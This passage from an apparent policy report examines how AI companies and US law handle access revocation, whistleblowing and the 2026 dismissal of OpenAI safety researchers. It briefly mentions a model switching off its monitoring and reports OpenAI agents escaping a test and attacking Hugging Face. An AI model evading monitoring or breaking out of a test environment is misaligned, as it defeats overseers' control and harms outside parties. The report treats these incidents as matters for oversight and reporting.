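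| The commissioners' reasons differed from the original charges | The judge must rule on each allegation in the letter, and can recommend amending it and allow more time | The employee must prepare a new defense |
| The FBI listened to his conversations with his lawyers and passed on reports | None in this procedure | The employee depends on other laws |
| Officials who opposed his advice pursued the case | The department forbids retaliation, and its inspector general can review a complaint | The clearance case continues during that review |

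Some protection existed long before 2022. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that the Defense Department had no authority to revoke the clearance of a contractor's employee based on statements from witnesses he could not question. The next year, President Eisenhower issued an order that let contractors' staff question most witnesses against them. The order remains one of the legal bases for the Energy Department's procedure.

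### Losing access at a private company

In most states, including California, a private AI company can usually dismiss an employee without a hearing or even a reason. But if the employee sues for discrimination or unlawful retaliation, the court can examine whether the stated reason was genuine. Having its own Sensitivity Levels does not by itself entitle a company to rely on *Egan*.

An employee who loses access but keeps the job may have little to sue over. The company could use the access agreements staff already sign to promise them written reasons and an appeal, and a court could then enforce that promise. But many employment contracts send disputes to private arbitration, so colleagues might never learn that the company had treated someone unfairly.

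A supplier's technician is in an even weaker position. The company can turn the technician away at the gate without dismissing anyone, and the supplier may then have no other work to offer. The contract between the company and the supplier could guarantee the technician a review, but only if either party asks for that term.

### Reporting danger without giving away secrets

The law matters most when the evidence itself is secret, but employees can usually report a danger without revealing how a model works. For example, an employee could tell an official that a model had switched off its monitoring on a certain date and that managers had ignored the incident.

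The safest way to report wrongdoing that involves classified information is through an inspector general with authority to receive it. Giving the same information to a journalist can be a crime. Staff and contractors of US intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether the report is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find the report credible, the person who made it can still go to the committees, but must first notify the agency and follow its instructions for protecting classified information.

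Most secrets at an AI company are trade secrets, and a different exception applies to them. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The protection covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. It doesn't cover people who report dangerous but legal conduct.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. It applies to developers that have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than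 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The table compares the main protections. The first two rows are California law and the last two are federal.

| Law | Who it protects | Who may receive the report | Remedy for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone at the company with authority to act | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees |
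| General whistleblower law | Any employee who reasonably suspects a violation of law | A government agency, or someone at the company with authority to act | Reinstatement, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Contractor whistleblower laws | Staff of federal contractors and subcontractors, on matters related to the contract or grant | Inspectors general, Congress, contract officials, courts, company investigators | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
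| Clearance retaliation rules | Federal staff and contractors' staff with clearances | Inspectors general, supervisors and other authorized officials | Restored position, back pay, up to $300,000 in damages |

SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors or most of a company's own staff, such as guards and data center technicians. If these workers report an illegal act, they must rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects them from retaliation by their own employer. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

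Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Each month they must update the person who made the report, and in most cases they must inform officers and directors every quarter. Anonymity is difficult at a site that logs everything. If two custodians were in the room when something went wrong, managers can easily guess which of them reported it. The company should at least keep its insider-threat analysts away from the channel's records.

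OpenAI's staff had pressed for better protection before SB 53. In 2024, current and former employees published an open letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who raise safety concerns (The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). Whistleblowers also told the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and nondisclosure terms were illegally restrictive (Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). Senators asked in the U.S. Senate's *Letter to OpenAI* whether the company followed the rules against retaliation that it imposed on its suppliers.

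A report may achieve nothing even when the person who makes it is protected. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests, according to a letter from members of Congress that cites The New York Times. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast. At US polar stations, many victims of harassment who did not report it did not trust that anyone would act.

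### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to examine the incident.

The dispute began with a leak to The Information, which reported on September 1 that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security staff later asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with its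 inquiry. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later. California generally bars employers from demanding access to personal messages, but makes an exception for investigations of misconduct.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. It described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their public letter covered, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal for this use, but that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes they mishandled.

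The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Contacts with outside safety groups and use of disappearing messages | OpenAI had authorized him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from what he shared |
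| Wang | Repeated access to an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face inquiry while they worked on it. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR or Hugging Face.

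Outsiders cannot settle this without the policies in force at the time, the surviving messages and the investigators' findings. Disappearing messages make it harder because they could have removed proof that a leak did or did not happen. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, and even the critical commentator thezvi accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that legal and ethical concerns can stop a company from explaining a dismissal. But many of the company's critics also remember that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, which he too disputed.

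No independent finding seems to have become public by early December 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They set a deadline of November 13, but no reply seems to have been published. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, but news reports of the suit do not mention the dismissals.

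SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is true. Their work probably made them covered employees, but the act does not protect conversations with an outside safety group or a journalist. Balesni says he also discussed his concerns about less transparent models with a board member and a senior executive. Those discussions could count as protected reports if he reasonably believed that the company's activities posed a catastrophic danger. He would still need evidence that they contributed to his dismissal.

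The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. In November the company signed agreements with four such groups, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models from inside. Apollo can speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

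Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. These terms limit leaks and rumors, but an employee who wants to report OpenAI in confidence would be safer going to the attorney general. Wang had earlier written on X that she worried staff would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

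### Suspending first and reviewing soon after

In a private company, one management team usually controls the investigation, the decision and the employee's job. This lets it act quickly, but an executive can use a security complaint to remove a critic. A separate judge makes such abuse harder. But if the judge had to hear both sides before the company could suspend anyone, a thief might have weeks to finish copying. Linwei Ding kept his access for three weeks after Google's first alert.

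A company can avoid much of this conflict by suspending an employee's access immediately, keeping them on full pay, and having an independent reviewer check the suspension within a few days. Suppose software reports on a Friday night that a weight custodian has copied an unusual file. The security team blocks the custodian's accounts and badge that night on reasonable suspicion. By Wednesday, a reviewer from outside both the custodian's management and the security team has read the evidence, heard the custodian's explanation, and either restored access or extended the suspension.

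A full decision could follow within 30 days and should require stronger proof, because it may end a career. If the company suspended 12 people a year on the Energy Department's timetable of 205 days each, it would lose almost seven years of work. With 30-day suspensions, it would lose about one. A quick review therefore saves work and is fairer, provided that investigators have enough time to examine the evidence.

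The reviewer needs to see company secrets, so the company must vet one more person. A reviewer paid by the company may also hesitate to rule against it. Several AI companies could share a small panel of retired judges on fixed terms, with an outside body assigning the cases. The panel could hear staff at remote sites by video, as the Energy Department's judges already can.

Some investigations have to stay secret at first, as when OpenAI was trying to identify the owner of a hidden recorder. In such cases, the reviewer could approve a few days of covert monitoring and hear the employee's side afterward.

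A suspended employee may also say that the company is punishing them for a report. The reviewer should then check when the employee made the report and whether anyone accused in it took part in the suspension. If an accused person did take part, someone else should decide whether the suspension continues, but the employee's access to the weights can stay blocked in the meantime.
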